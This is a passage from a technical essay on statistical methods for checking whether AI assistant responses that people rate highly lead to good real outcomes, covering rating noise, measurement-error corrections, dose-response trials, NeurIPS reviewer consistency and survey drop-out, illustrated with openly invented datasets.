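Testing several outcomes also increases the sample size needed. To detect a difference of 0.30 with 90% power in a single test, a study needs 233 people per group. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 per group because they used a stricter threshold to limit false positives across their many tests. Their figure corresponds to a significance level of about 0.4%.

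A developer who finds no significant fall can conclude that the new version is safe only if the confidence interval also excludes any fall large enough to matter. If the two versions are truly equal, ruling out a fall of d with 80% power takes as many people as the formula gives for detecting a fall of d. A trial with 175 people per group can therefore rule out a fall of 0.30 standard deviations but not one of 0.10.

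A randomized experiment can require a smaller sample than an analysis of logged data, because everyone in a group receives a strongly selected response. Suppose the candidate answers to each person's request are distributed as in dataset B. The average outcome then falls from 0.59 with best-of-10 to 0.33 with best-of-100. Detecting this fall takes about 175 people per group, or 350 in all, compared with about 3,000 logged pairs. Detecting the smaller fall of 0.08 between best-of-10 and best-of-30 takes nearly 1,900 people per group.

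### Why three doses can miss a peak

A trial with badly chosen doses can miss a decline, however many people take part. In dataset B, the average outcome is 0.00 for unselected responses and 0.03 for best-of-1,000. A developer whose trial compared only these two doses might conclude that selection makes no difference and miss the peak near best-of-10.

A third dose helps, but it can still mislead. Suppose the average outcome at dose λ is

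50 + 10λ − 2λ² − 6λ³

The curve peaks at about 54, near a dose of 0.64, and then falls by 2 points by a dose of 1. A trial with doses of −1, 0 and 1 would miss this decline, because its averages of 44, 50 and 52 would look like a steady improvement.

λ³ equals λ at doses of −1, 0 and 1, so 10λ − 6λ³ and 4λ give the same values there. No amount of data at these doses can therefore distinguish a straight rise from one that bends back. A parabola also fits the three points exactly, so no point is left over to check its shape. Here the parabola would be 50 + 4λ − 2λ², which peaks at a dose of 1, the strongest in the trial.

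Testing five doses makes the bend visible. The averages in this example are 45.25 at −0.5 and 53.75 at 0.5, so outcomes fall between 0.5 and 1. The steering trial's ratings had a similar pattern. Its dose-response curves for engagement and likeability had a positive linear term and negative quadratic and cubic terms, and both ratings were highest at 0.5, a dose that a trial with only −1, 0 and 1 would not have tested.

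Meta tested weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on hearts. Predicted helpfulness fell with each increase, but a weight much smaller than 0.1 might have raised it. The human study by Liang and colleagues had only two versions, trained on different feedback, so it cannot show the shape of a curve.

With a fixed total number of people, testing more doses leaves fewer people at each one. Fitting a smooth curve through all the groups recovers some of the lost precision, but only if the curve has roughly the right shape. A small pilot can help decide which doses to test. The steering researchers first tested seven doses on 297 people and dropped the extremes of −1.5 and 1.5 before the main trials. Because ratings are available immediately, a pilot can also show the dose at which they stop rising. For a developer who trains on ratings, most of the doses in the main trial should lie between the current assistant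 and that point.

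## How noise in ratings can imitate or hide divergence

A randomized trial compares the outcomes of whole groups, so a few careless ratings have little effect. The other tools sort conversations by rating, so random errors affect which conversations count as the best-rated. Depending on their distribution, these errors can hide a reversal in the outcome-by-rating curve or create one that would not appear with careful ratings.

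### Normal noise flattens the whole curve

Let T be the rating a person would give with enough time and attention, and let the actual rating be R = T + U, where U is random error, or *noise*. T differs from the true value V in the theory above, because even a careful judgement can be wrong about the outcome.

Suppose the ratings in dataset A are careful judgements, T, and we add normal noise with the same variance, 1. The reliability is then 0.5. On average, half of any high rating is noise, so conversations rated 2 have an average T of 1. The average outcome at rating R changes from 0.5R to 0.25R, so the curve is half as steep but still straight.

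Noise of this kind multiplies the overall correlation by the square root of the reliability, which lowers it from 0.5 to 0.35. After range restriction, the correlation in the top decile is 0.15, compared with 0.23 without the noise. Applying the range-restriction formula to the observed 0.35 gives the right benchmark, but distinguishing 0.15 from zero takes about 330 top-decile pairs, compared with 145 for 0.23.

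The same noise almost hides the reversal in dataset B. The peak of the curve moves from the 90th percentile of ratings to the 98th, and the correlation in the top decile rises from −0.19 to about zero. Distinguishing B from a straight line by this correlation takes about 360 top-decile pairs instead of 46.

Noise also makes B less dangerous for a developer who selects on these ratings. The average outcome is 0.51 in the top decile and 0.49 in the top 1%, compared with 0.63 and 0.26 without noise. If careful judgement itself is wrong about the items it rates highest, more reliable ratings make strict selection more harmful.

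### Tweedie's formula

The curve in A stays straight because both the judgements and the noise are normal. A formula that the statistician Herbert Robbins credited to Maurice Tweedie in 1956 covers judgements of any distribution. Torres (2026), in *Tweedie Calculus*, traces it back to a 1926 paper by Dyson, who attributed it to Arthur Eddington. If the noise is normal with variance σ² and independent of T, then

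E[T | R = r] = r + σ² f′(r) / f(r)

where f is the density of the observed ratings and f′ is its slope. To derive it, write f(r) as the average of the noise density at r − T over all judgements T. Differentiating a normal density multiplies it by −(r − T)/σ², so f′(r) = f(r) × (E[T | R = r] − r)/σ². Rearranging gives the formula.

The correction moves each rating towards values where ratings are more common. The slope of the density, f′, is negative above the peak, so high ratings overstate the judgement behind them. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) uses the formula to correct this overstatement among the largest of many noisy estimates. If the ratings are normal with mean zero and variance s², f′(r)/f(r) equals −r/s². The correction is then proportional to r, so if outcomes follow a straight line when plotted against judgement, they also follow one when plotted against ratings.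 With other distributions of ratings, the line generally bends.

Suppose half of the answers are good and half are bad, careful ratings are +1 and −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The formula gives an average careful rating of 0.76 at R = 1, 0.96 at R = 2 and 0.995 at R = 3. If outcomes are proportional to careful ratings, the curve of outcomes against R levels off at the top even though careful raters have made no mistake. No careful rating exceeds +1, so the highest values of R include more positive noise.

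Differentiating the formula once more shows that the average careful judgement rises with the rating at a rate of Var(T | R = r)/σ², which is never negative. If outcomes rise with careful judgement, normal noise of constant size can therefore flatten the curve but cannot make it fall. A clear fall at high ratings means either that outcomes get worse as careful judgement rises in that range, or that the noise is not normal or varies in size.

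### A few careless raters can reverse the curve

In a fourth invented dataset, D, 95% of raters are careful. Their ratings follow a standard normal distribution, and the average outcome is 0.62 times the rating. The other 5% rate at random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The overall correlation is 0.95 × 0.62 / √1.4 = 0.5, as in the other datasets.

Only about one careful rater in 30,000 gives a rating above 4, but one careless rater in 11 does. The average outcome at each rating is 0.62 times the rating, multiplied by the share of careful raters at that rating:

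| Rating | Share from careful raters | Average outcome, careful raters | Average outcome, all raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 91% | 1.24 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 51% | 1.86 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 4% | 2.48 | 0.11 |

The curve for all raters peaks at about 2.4, near the 98th percentile, and then falls almost to zero. The heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier have a similar effect, but in this example 5% of raters are enough to produce it, and no distribution is heavy-tailed.

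The reversal is real for a system that selects on single ratings. Keeping the top 6% of conversations gives an average outcome of 0.98, keeping the top 1% gives 0.34, and the top 0.1% do no better than conversations picked at random. However, the reversal is spurious as evidence about what careful raters value, so a developer would be wrong to conclude from it that people give their highest ratings to harmful answers.

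With enough data, selecting responses by a reward model's predictions would not reproduce the reversal. The model learns the average rating of each kind of response, and random ratings average out to zero, so it would predict 0.95 times the careful judgement.

### What each tool would show

The table compares dataset A, A with normal noise at reliability 0.5, and D.

| Measure | A | A with noise | D |
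|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation in the top decile | 0.23 | 0.15 | −0.17 |
| Change in average outcome from rating 2 to 3 | +0.50 | +0.25 | −0.17 |
| Change in 5th percentile of outcomes from rating 2 to 3 | +0.50 | +0.25 | −0.88 |
| λ(10%), best outcomes | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| λ(1%), best outcomes | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Average outcome, top 10% by rating | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Average outcome, top 1% by rating | 1.33 | 0.94 | 0.34 |

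The top-decile correlation in D is almost the same as B's −0.19, so it cannot tell careless raters from a failure of careful judgement.

Quantile regression exaggerates the problem in D. Between ratings 2 and 3, the 5th percentile falls about five times as far as the average. The low outcomes come from ordinary conversations that careless raters happened to rate highly, but the pattern looks like harm to a minority. Chen, Luan and colleagues (2024) note in *Adjusting for bias due to measurement error in functional quantile regression models* that the direction of the bias depends on the model.

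A tail-dependence estimate at a single threshold can mislead. With normal noise, A has a λ(10%) of 0.24, close to B's 0.23 without noise. An analyst therefore has to compare λ(p) with the value expected at the observed correlation, not with a value calculated for perfect ratings.

Noise can also remove tail dependence. In dataset C, the coefficient is 0.30, meaning that three in ten of the highest-rated conversations have outcomes among the very best. With normal noise at reliability 0.5, λ(p) drops to 0.16 at the top 1% and 0.10 at the top 0.1%, and its limit is zero. Any smaller amount of normal noise would also make the limit zero, because two normal variables have no tail dependence unless they are perfectly correlated. The coefficient for the worst outcomes, which was the warning sign in C, also goes to zero. Tail dependence remains if careful judgements have a much heavier tail than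 the noise, because extreme ratings still come from extreme judgements.

An outcome curve computed from logged ratings correctly describes what happens when a developer selects on those same noisy ratings. It becomes biased when the developer applies it to a different score, such as the average of several ratings or a reward model's score.

### Ceilings and noise that varies

On a five-point scale, raters who think an answer deserves more than a five can only give it a five. Suppose 40% of conversations get fives and 30% get fours, and raters otherwise judge as in datasets A and B. The average outcome is then higher for fives than for fours, by 0.55 in A and 0.54 in B. B's reversal disappears because many good conversations below the 90th percentile also get fives, and are averaged with the ones above it.

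A ceiling can also create a reversal. Suppose that 20% of the raters in A give every conversation a five, while the rest give fives to their best 10% and fours to the next 30%. The average outcome is then 0.35 for fours but only 0.25 for fives, because most of the fives come from raters whose ratings carry no information. The overall correlation is still 0.34.

A finer scale helps only if people spread their ratings across it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. The ratings within a conversation typically spanned 52 points, so they did separate responses. But when the same people stated how important various qualities were to them, helpfulness averaged 90 out of 100, and 33 people gave all seven qualities the same importance.

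For these importance ratings, Chen, Zheng and Zhu subtracted each person's average and divided by that person's standard deviation. Doing the same to ratings of responses would exclude people who always give fives, because their standard deviation is zero. It would also remove real differences between people in how good their answers were. Finer corrections for individual habits need more data. People in PRISM differed consistently in how much they rewarded features such as length, but a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate those differences well.

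Noise can also vary with the quality of the answer. If raters agree about excellent and terrible answers but not about mediocre ones, many mediocre answers will be among the highest rated, as in Kwa and colleagues' counterexample. Two ratings of each conversation can reveal this. If the noise is normal and constant in size, the difference between the two ratings has the same spread whatever their average. A spread that changes with the average suggests that the noise varies, as in D, where the spread is much wider among the highest averages.

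Torres extends Tweedie's formula to normal noise whose variance differs between cases. An analyst who knows each case's noise variance groups the cases by variance and applies the formula within each group, using that group's density of ratings.

### Averaging several ratings

If k people rate each conversation and their errors are independent, the reliability of their average rating is kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the reliability of one rating. When ρ is 0.5, averaging four ratings raises the reliability to 2/2.5 = 0.8. In noisy A, this raises the overall correlation from 0.35 to 0.45 and the top-decile correlation from 0.15 to 0.20.

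Averaging also works well in D, if careful raters of the same conversation agree. With four ratings per conversation, the average outcome is 1.14, 1.67 and 2.09 at average ratings of 2, 3 and 4 respectively. The reversal disappears because one careless rater among four can rarely push the average that high. But in B with normal noise, averaging would make the reversal easier to see, so adding raters helps distinguish the two explanations.

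Averaging ratings cancels out raters' errors only if they are independent, which is a doubtful assumption. In PRISM, ratings were at least as strongly associated with features such as length, formatting and the wording of refusals as with text measures of the qualities people had been asked about. If raters share a preference for long answers that does not help them later, averaging a thousand ratings preserves that error. Outside raters also judge only the transcript, so their ratings may measure something different from the satisfaction of the person who asked.

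An analyst should estimate reliability from the full range of conversations. Suppose two ratings have a correlation of 0.5 overall. Among conversations in the top decile of their average, the correlation is −0.33, as if the raters contradicted each other. This happens because a conversation with a merely good rating from one rater needs an excellent rating from the other to get a high average. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, found this problem in grant reviews. An earlier study had reported zero agreement between reviewers of top-quality applications. Erosheva and colleagues used the complete range of applications submitted to the NIH and to the American Institute of Biological Sciences, a scientific association that runs peer review for funders, to show that an estimate of zero among the best applications is likely even when reviewers agree to some extent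 overall.

### Selecting on one rating and checking with another

Geneticists have a similar problem when they pick the gene variants with the strongest apparent effects, because they tend to overestimate those effects. One remedy, described in *Winner's curse in rare variant analysis*, is to split the sample, choose the variants in one part and estimate their effects in the other, so that luck in the first part doesn't affect the estimates.

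With two independent ratings, R₁ and R₂, an analyst can sort conversations by R₁ and average R₂ at each level. If the errors in R₂ average zero, this gives the average careful judgement directly, without assuming that the noise in R₁ is normal. In D, a fixed 5% of second ratings are random, so the averages of R₂ are 5% too small throughout, but their pattern is still right:

| First rating | Average second rating | Average outcome | Outcome divided by second rating |
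|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.72 | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.65 |

The second rating falls exactly as the outcome does, so noise in the first rating explains the whole reversal. In B with normal noise, the second rating keeps rising by half a point for each point of the first, while the outcome in the top decile hardly rises, a difference that noise in the first rating cannot explain.

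In a real sample the ratio is unstable when the second rating is near zero. It is better to multiply each second rating by the ratio of the two slopes, computed over the whole sample, subtract the product from the outcome, and test whether the difference declines as R₁ rises within the top decile. A decline suggests that careful judgement predicts outcomes less well there. The test assumes that outcomes would otherwise be proportional to careful judgement and that the second error is independent of both the first error and the outcome. The two errors are not independent if the same person gives both ratings a minute apart, because both ratings reflect the same mood.

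### Simulation-extrapolation

Asking everyone for a second rating is expensive. Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) needs repeated ratings for only part of the sample. It makes the noise worse on purpose, measures how the result changes, and extrapolates back to no noise:

1. Estimate the noise variance from the conversations with two ratings. It is half the average squared difference between them.
2. Add normal noise with s times that variance to every rating and refit the curve. Repeat this many times for each of several values of s, and average the results.
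3. Fit a quadratic to the averages as a function of s.
4. Read off its value at s = −1, where the total noise would be zero.

In noisy A, the slope is 0.25 at s = 0, 0.167 at s = 1 and 0.125 at s = 2. The quadratic through these points gives 0.375 at s = −1. The true slope is 0.5, so SIMEX corrects only half of the error. If the noise had half the variance, SIMEX would raise the slope from 0.33 to 0.45, much closer to the true value.

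*Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (Sedki, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 combinations of error correction and curve fitting on 1,500 simulated datasets. Each dataset had 2,000 to 30,000 cases with a yes-or-no outcome, and 250 or 750 cases had a second measurement. The noise had either half the variance of the true predictor or the same variance. The teams applying the methods did not know the true curves in the first stages. They expected SIMEX to do worst, but the version of it that extrapolates the height of the curve separately at each point was the most accurate overall.

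The result for a J-shaped curve is encouraging because detecting tail divergence also requires finding a turning point. With penalized splines, a type of smooth curve, pointwise SIMEX had a mean squared error of 0.006, almost as low as the 0.005 obtained from noise-free data. Regression calibration, which replaces each measurement with its expected true value, had an error of 0.086. But for a curve that levels off, the most accurate version of regression calibration had an error of 0.006, compared with 0.014 for pointwise SIMEX with penalized splines. If an analyst suspects a plateau, it makes sense to try both methods.

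Sedki and colleagues measured accuracy only over the central 95% of true values, to avoid regions with little data. Their results therefore don't cover the top 2.5%, where best-of-n with a large n makes most of its selections. SIMEX also assumes that the noise is independent of the judgement and has the same variance for everyone. Normally distributed noise of this kind cannot produce a reversal, so anyone applying SIMEX to D would attribute the reversal to careful judgement.

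Chen, Luan and colleagues adapt SIMEX to quantile regression, again using repeated measurements to estimate the noise. Their second method is faster but assumes normal noise. It replaces each person's measurements with a predicted true value between that person's average and the overall average. For ratings, this would change the order of conversations only if some have more raters than others. A conversation with one rating of five would then move further towards the overall average than a conversation with ten ratings of five.

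### Deconvolution and its slow convergence

*Deconvolution* is a way to estimate the whole distribution of careful judgements. A distribution's characteristic function is the average of e^(iωx) over its values x, where i is the imaginary unit and ω is a frequency. If R = T + U, where R is the rating, T is the careful judgement and U is independent noise, then the characteristic function of R is the product of those of T and U. An analyst can divide the characteristic function of R by that of U to get that of T, and then use the result to calculate the distribution of T.

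For normal noise with variance σ², the divisor is e^(−σ²ω²/2), which is tiny at high frequencies, so dividing by it greatly magnifies small sampling errors. Torres notes that the error may then shrink only logarithmically as the sample grows. If it is proportional to 1/log n, going from a thousand ratings to a million only halves it. Tweedie's formula is easier to use because it requires only the density of the ratings and its slope at one point. If its error shrinks as n^(−1/5), the same increase in data cuts the error to a quarter.

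*Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes a practical way to estimate the density, which starts by dividing the range of values into intervals of equal width and counting the cases in each. These counts are small at the highest ratings, so the estimated slope is unreliable where an analyst of tail divergence needs it. Both methods also require knowing the distribution of the noise. Two ratings per case are enough to estimate its variance, but not to show whether 5% of the raters were careless.

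*Nonparametric Identification and Estimation with Non-Classical Errors-in-Variables* (Evdokimov and Zeleneev, 2023) relaxes the usual assumptions about noise by allowing errors that depend on the true value, which would cover raters who disagree mostly about mediocre answers. The method needs an *instrumental variable*, a further measure that is related to the true value and meets certain conditions, and its theory relies on an approximation for small errors. At a reliability of 0.5, the noise varies as much as the judgement itself, so the approximation may be poor.

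### The NeurIPS experiment

In 2014, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS measured the noise in its own ratings by sending 10% of its submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers they both judged. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), by the conference's programme chairs Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, analyzes the scores and follows the papers' citations over the next seven years.

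Cortes and Lawrence split the variance of reviewers' scores into three parts: 1.28 from reviewers' shared opinion of each paper, 0.24 from differences in how generous reviewers were, and 1.27 from reviewers' individual opinions of particular papers. An organizer can estimate each reviewer's generosity and remove it. The remaining variance is half shared opinion and half individual opinion, so a single adjusted score has a reliability of 0.5, as in the noisy version of dataset A.

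The two committees' scores for the same papers had a correlation of 0.55. If each committee had three reviewers with independent errors, the formula for averages would give 0.75. With 166 papers, the 95% interval for the observed correlation is about 0.43 to 0.65, so the gap is probably not due to chance. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced each other, in which case averaging their scores would remove less error than the formula implies.

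Reviewers' scores had a correlation of only 0.05 with later citations among 414 accepted papers, but 0.22 among 680 rejected ones. Reviewers seemed able to recognize weak papers but not to rank good ones, though range restriction and noise could produce much of the difference between these correlations.

Noise in the scores lowers the correlation among both accepted and rejected papers. If the noise is normal, it flattens the slope by the same factor in both groups, so it cannot explain a difference in slope. Range restriction, however, can explain a difference in correlation. About a quarter of the submissions were accepted. If scores were normal and acceptance depended only on them, the variance in scores would be 24% of the overall variance among accepted papers and 53% among rejected papers. A correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would then imply about 0.29 among all submissions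 and 0.15 among accepted papers.

With perfectly reliable committee scores, the correlation among all submissions would be 0.29/√0.55, or about 0.40. Noise lowers it to 0.29, and range restriction lowers it further to 0.15 among accepted papers. Chance could produce the remaining drop, from 0.15 to 0.05, since a gap at least that large would arise about one time in 13, given the uncertainty in both correlations. The 95% interval for accepted papers runs from −0.05 to 0.15, so the data are consistent with both a steady relation and no relation among those papers.

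Two features of the data make the comparison less certain. First, acceptance itself can raise a paper's citations, as Cortes and Lawrence discuss. Rejected papers with good scores probably had a better chance of acceptance at another prominent conference, which could have inflated the 0.22. Second, committees did not decide by score alone. If they accepted some low-scoring papers because they saw unusual promise in them, the correlation among accepted papers would be too low, as in the earlier example of selection on the outcome.

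NeurIPS repeated the duplicate reviews in 2021. In *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report that the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, and that one committee would have rejected half of the papers the other accepted. If scores are normally distributed, these decisions imply a correlation of about 0.56 between committees, almost the same as in 2014.

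The committees agreed least about the best papers. One chose 29 for prominent presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. They would have shared about one paper if they had chosen independently at random, and about six if their scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.56. Under the second assumption, they would share three or fewer about one time in eight, so the small overlap is only weak evidence that ratings are noisier at the top, as they are in dataset D. Some authors also put more effort into answering the reviews of the copy with the better scores, which could have increased disagreement at every quality level.

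*Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) also found only weak positive correlations between scores and citations at most conferences, and a negligible one at NeurIPS. It considered only accepted papers with at least one citation, which restricted the range of both scores and citations.

*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) measured how much submissions to ICLR, another machine-learning conference, disrupted later research. The average disruptiveness score was 0.760 for 8,586 accepted papers and 0.762 for 13,716 rejected ones. The top decile included 9.5% of accepted papers and 10.3% of rejected ones. Range restriction cannot explain this null result, because the comparison includes papers from the whole range of reviewers' scores. Ordinary noise would weaken a relation but not remove it, so reviewers' scores probably have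 little to do with this kind of outcome, however many reviewers a conference adds.

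## How noisy, delayed and missing outcomes distort the results

An error in the outcome changes only the outcome recorded for a conversation. Unlike an error in the rating, it never moves the conversation into the wrong rating group. Let V again be the true value and Y = V + e the recorded outcome, where e is the outcome error.

### Outcome error that averages zero

If e averages zero at every rating, the average of Y at each rating equals the average of V. The outcome-by-rating curve, its slope and any best-of-n curve computed from it are therefore unbiased. Correlations and tail-dependence measures are still biased, because they depend on how widely the outcomes scatter.

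The table compares dataset A with two noisy versions of it. Normally distributed noise lowers reliability to 0.5 for the ratings in one version and for the outcomes in the other.

| Measure | A | Noise in ratings | Noise in outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the curve | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Overall correlation | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Correlation in the top decile | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| λ(10%), best outcomes | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
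| λ(1%), best outcomes | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Average outcome, top 1% by rating | 1.33 | 0.94 | 1.33 |

The correlations and joint-extreme rates are the same whether the ratings or the outcomes are noisy. A developer therefore can't tell from a weak correlation whether selecting by rating would bring the full benefit or a reduced one.

Outcome noise does reduce precision. In dataset A, it raises the variance of the scatter from 0.75 to 1.75, so estimating the slope equally well takes 2.3 times as many conversations. In dataset B, it takes about 100 top-decile pairs to distinguish the reversal from a straight line using the top-decile correlation. Without noise it takes 46, and with the same noise in the ratings instead it takes 360.

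Errors in a yes-or-no outcome cannot average zero among true successes or among true failures, because a success can only be recorded too low and a failure only too high. Suppose 10% of successes are recorded as failures and 20% of failures as successes. The recorded success rate is then 0.20 + 0.70 × the true rate, so a rise from 60% to 70% is recorded as a rise from 62% to 69%. If these error rates are the same at every rating, differences in success rate between ratings shrink but keep their direction.

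### Why outcome error distorts percentiles

Positive and negative errors cancel in an average, but they can still shift a percentile, which depends on how many cases lie below a given value. More outcomes usually lie just above the 5th percentile than just below it, so noise moves more cases down past that value than up, making the measured percentile too low.

If the true scatter is the same at every rating, as in A, the percentile drops equally everywhere and its slope does not change. The slope does change in the earlier example where well-being scores spread out as ratings rise. Suppose the scores in that example also contain normal error with a standard deviation of 8 points:

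| Rating | Average outcome | True 5th percentile | Measured 5th percentile | True share below 40 | Measured share below 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 42.1 | 35.6 | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 56 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 5.5% | 10.6% |
| 5 | 60 | 37.0 | 33.5 | 7.7% | 10.7% |

The measurement error lowers the 5th percentile most where the true scatter is small, so the slope of the 5th percentile changes from −1.3 to about −0.5 per rating point. The slope of the 95th percentile falls from 5.3 to about 4.5. At every rating, severe harm looks more common than it is, but the threefold difference in its frequency between the lowest and highest ratings disappears.

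The error also increases the number of conversations needed, especially for the 5th percentile. Showing that the average rises takes about 175 conversations instead of 110, while showing that the 5th percentile falls takes about 11,000 instead of 1,000.

Hausman, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Errors in the Dependent Variable of Quantile Regression Models*, call this pull "compression bias". They prove that with one predictor and independent error that can take any value, every estimated slope lies strictly between the smallest and largest true slopes, provided the true slopes differ. Quantile regression places its line so that the share of outcomes below it has no overall trend as the predictor rises. If the fitted slope were no larger than the smallest true slope, the outcomes would climb relative to the line and the share below it would keep falling, which contradicts that condition.

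Outcome error that is independent of the rating cannot by itself create a decline if the true percentile lines are straight. If all the true lines rise with the rating, every fitted line will rise too. Under these conditions, a clearly negative slope at the 5th percentile is evidence of a real decline at some percentile.

Hausman and colleagues measured the bias from noisy outcomes in 500 simulated datasets of 100,000 cases each. One of the true slopes rose from 1.11 at the 10th percentile to 2.46 at the 90th. When the outcome contained normal error with variance 16, ordinary quantile regression gave average slopes of 1.37 and 2.11, which made the difference between them 45% too small. This bias does not shrink as the sample grows.

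### Correcting percentiles for outcome error

Hausman and colleagues correct the bias by estimating all the percentile lines together with the distribution of the error. Let a(u) + b(u)R be the true outcome of someone at percentile u with rating R, and let f be the density of the error. The density of the recorded outcome Y is then

∫₀¹ f(Y − a(u) − b(u)R) du

For each case, the formula includes every percentile line the true outcome might lie on and how likely the error separating that line from the recorded outcome would be. A computer then searches for the lines and the error distribution that make the whole dataset most probable. The method can separate error from real scatter because the error has the same distribution at every rating, while the real scatter changes with the rating.

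In simulations with two predictors, the method's average bias was 0.6% and 1.5% of the two true slopes, compared with 12% and 22% for ordinary quantile regression. Hausman and colleagues also applied the method to self-reported wages of white men in their forties in the US census. In the 2000 data, its estimate of the wage gain associated with an extra year of education at the 98th percentile of wages was 17 percentage points higher than that of ordinary quantile regression. In the 1990 data, the two methods' estimates did not differ significantly. The true wages are unknown, so the evidence that the method works comes from the simulations.

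The method needs no second measurement of the outcome, but at least one predictor must be continuous, which rules out using a five-point rating on its own. The measurement error must also be independent of both the rating and the true outcome. If the error is exactly normal, the estimates may converge only at the rate 1/log n, which is as slow as deconvolution.

Su (2026), in *Endogenous Quantile Regression with Measurement Error in Dependent Variable*, extends the method to predictors that are related to unobserved causes of the outcome. This requires an instrumental variable, which shifts the predictor but has no other connection with the outcome or its error. The estimator has two steps:

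1. Find where each case's predictor ranks among cases with the same value of the instrument. This rank captures the part of the predictor that the instrument does not explain.
2. Estimate the percentile lines and the error distribution as before, but use a copula to allow for a relation between this rank and the person's percentile in the outcome.

The error must have mean zero and be independent of the true outcome, the predictor and the instrument. The instrument must also be strong enough that every rank from step 1 can occur at every value of the predictor, which Su acknowledges is a strong assumption.

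In 500 simulated datasets of 5,000 cases, Su's estimator had an average absolute bias of about 4% of the true slope. The bias was 43% for ordinary quantile regression, 24% for a method that corrects only for unobserved causes, and 35% for Hausman and colleagues' method, which corrects only for outcome error. The simulated data largely met the estimator's assumptions, and Su has not yet applied it to real data.

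A developer who selects by rating has little use for the instrument. Giving an answer a five does not cause a good outcome, so the developer needs to know how well ratings predict outcomes, whatever the reason. Su's method is better suited to causal questions, such as how hours of use affect the lowest percentiles of well-being. Randomly assigned daily time limits could serve as the instrument for that question.

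### Noise that grows with the rating

The corrections above assume that measurement error has the same spread at every rating. Suppose true well-being averages 52 for conversations rated 1 and 60 for those rated 5, with a standard deviation of 10 for both. The 5th percentile of true well-being then rises from 35.6 at a rating of 1 to 43.6 at a rating of 5. But if the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 for ratings of 1 and 14 for ratings of 5, the measured 5th percentile falls from 35.2 to 31.7, which looks like harm to a minority.

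This pattern could arise if people give their highest ratings to ambitious plans, whose results are hard to judge with a short questionnaire. The averages are still correct, so the false signal appears only in the percentiles and in the rates of very good and very bad outcomes.

Measuring the outcome twice can reveal whether its error varies with the rating, just as a second rating can reveal uneven noise in ratings. If the two errors are independent and the true outcome did not change in between, the two measurements will differ more at ratings where the error is larger.

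### When the same person reports the rating and the outcome

The average outcome error can also differ between ratings, which biases the outcome curve itself. This is likely when the person who gave the rating also reports the outcome. Someone who praised a plan may be reluctant to admit that it failed, and a cheerful person may rate both the plan and its outcome highly.

If self-justification adds half a point to the reported outcome for each rating point, the slope above the 90th percentile in B changes from −0.4 to +0.1, and the decline disappears. Below that percentile, the slope rises from 0.6 to 1.1, so the bend is as sharp as before and a test for a change in slope can still detect it. If self-justification mainly affects the people who gave the highest ratings, it can also remove the bend.

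High expectations could have the opposite effect. If people who gave a five expected more, they may describe the same result as a disappointment, which would produce spurious divergence.

These biases are probably smaller when people can easily see the outcome, as Liang and colleagues' shoppers could. But people cannot report harm they have not noticed, such as the false beliefs in some of the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied.

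Waiting a few weeks between asking for a rating and asking about the outcome lets a passing mood fade but does not remove a lasting tendency to give high marks. If each person rates several conversations, the analyst can remove that tendency by subtracting the person's average rating from each rating and their average reported outcome from each reported outcome. This does not remove a person's wish to justify a particular rating. Records that don't depend on the user's opinion, such as product returns or test results, avoid both problems.

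### Drop-out can turn an advantage into a reversal

Many users never answer a follow-up question. Suppose that 70% of people do well after a conversation in the top decile of ratings, compared with 60% after other conversations. In the top decile, people who did well answer the follow-up 30% of the time, perhaps because they have moved on, while those who did badly answer 60% of the time. Everyone else answers 40% of the time. With 10,000 conversations, the survey gives these results:

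| Group | Conversations | Did well | Answers from those who did well | Other answers | Apparent share who did well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top decile | 1,000 | 70% | 210 | 180 | 54% |
| The rest | 9,000 | 60% | 2,160 | 1,440 | 60% |

An advantage of 10 percentage points now looks like a disadvantage of 6, and that difference would be statistically significant in a conventional test. A larger survey would only make the wrong result look more certain. The problem can't be detected from response rates either, because they are 39% in the top decile and 40% elsewhere.

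*Inverse-probability weighting* gives each answer a weight of 1 divided by that person's chance of answering. If those chances are correct, the top decile's 210 good reports count as 210 / 0.3 = 700 and its 180 bad ones as 180 / 0.6 = 300, which restores the correct 70% share of good outcomes. But the chances depend on the outcome, which the analyst doesn't know for people who didn't answer.

In practice, analysts estimate each person's chance of answering from information they have about everyone. Weighting by rating group alone does not change the top-decile estimate here, because every answer in that group gets the same weight of 1/0.39. Suppose the log also records who came back with the same problem within a week. In the top decile, 20% of those who did well came back, compared with 80% of those who did badly. Whatever their outcome, people who came back answer the survey 70% of the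 time, and people who didn't come back answer it 20% of the time. These figures produce the same 210 and 180 answers as before. With weights of 1/0.7 and 1/0.2, the estimated share who did well is again 70%, although the unequal weights reduce the precision of the 390 answers to that of about 275 equally weighted ones.

The weights work because answering is unrelated to the outcome, both among people who came back and among those who did not. Statisticians call such data "missing at random". The analyst cannot confirm this assumption from the answers alone, but could check it by finding a random sample of the people who did not answer and learning how they fared.

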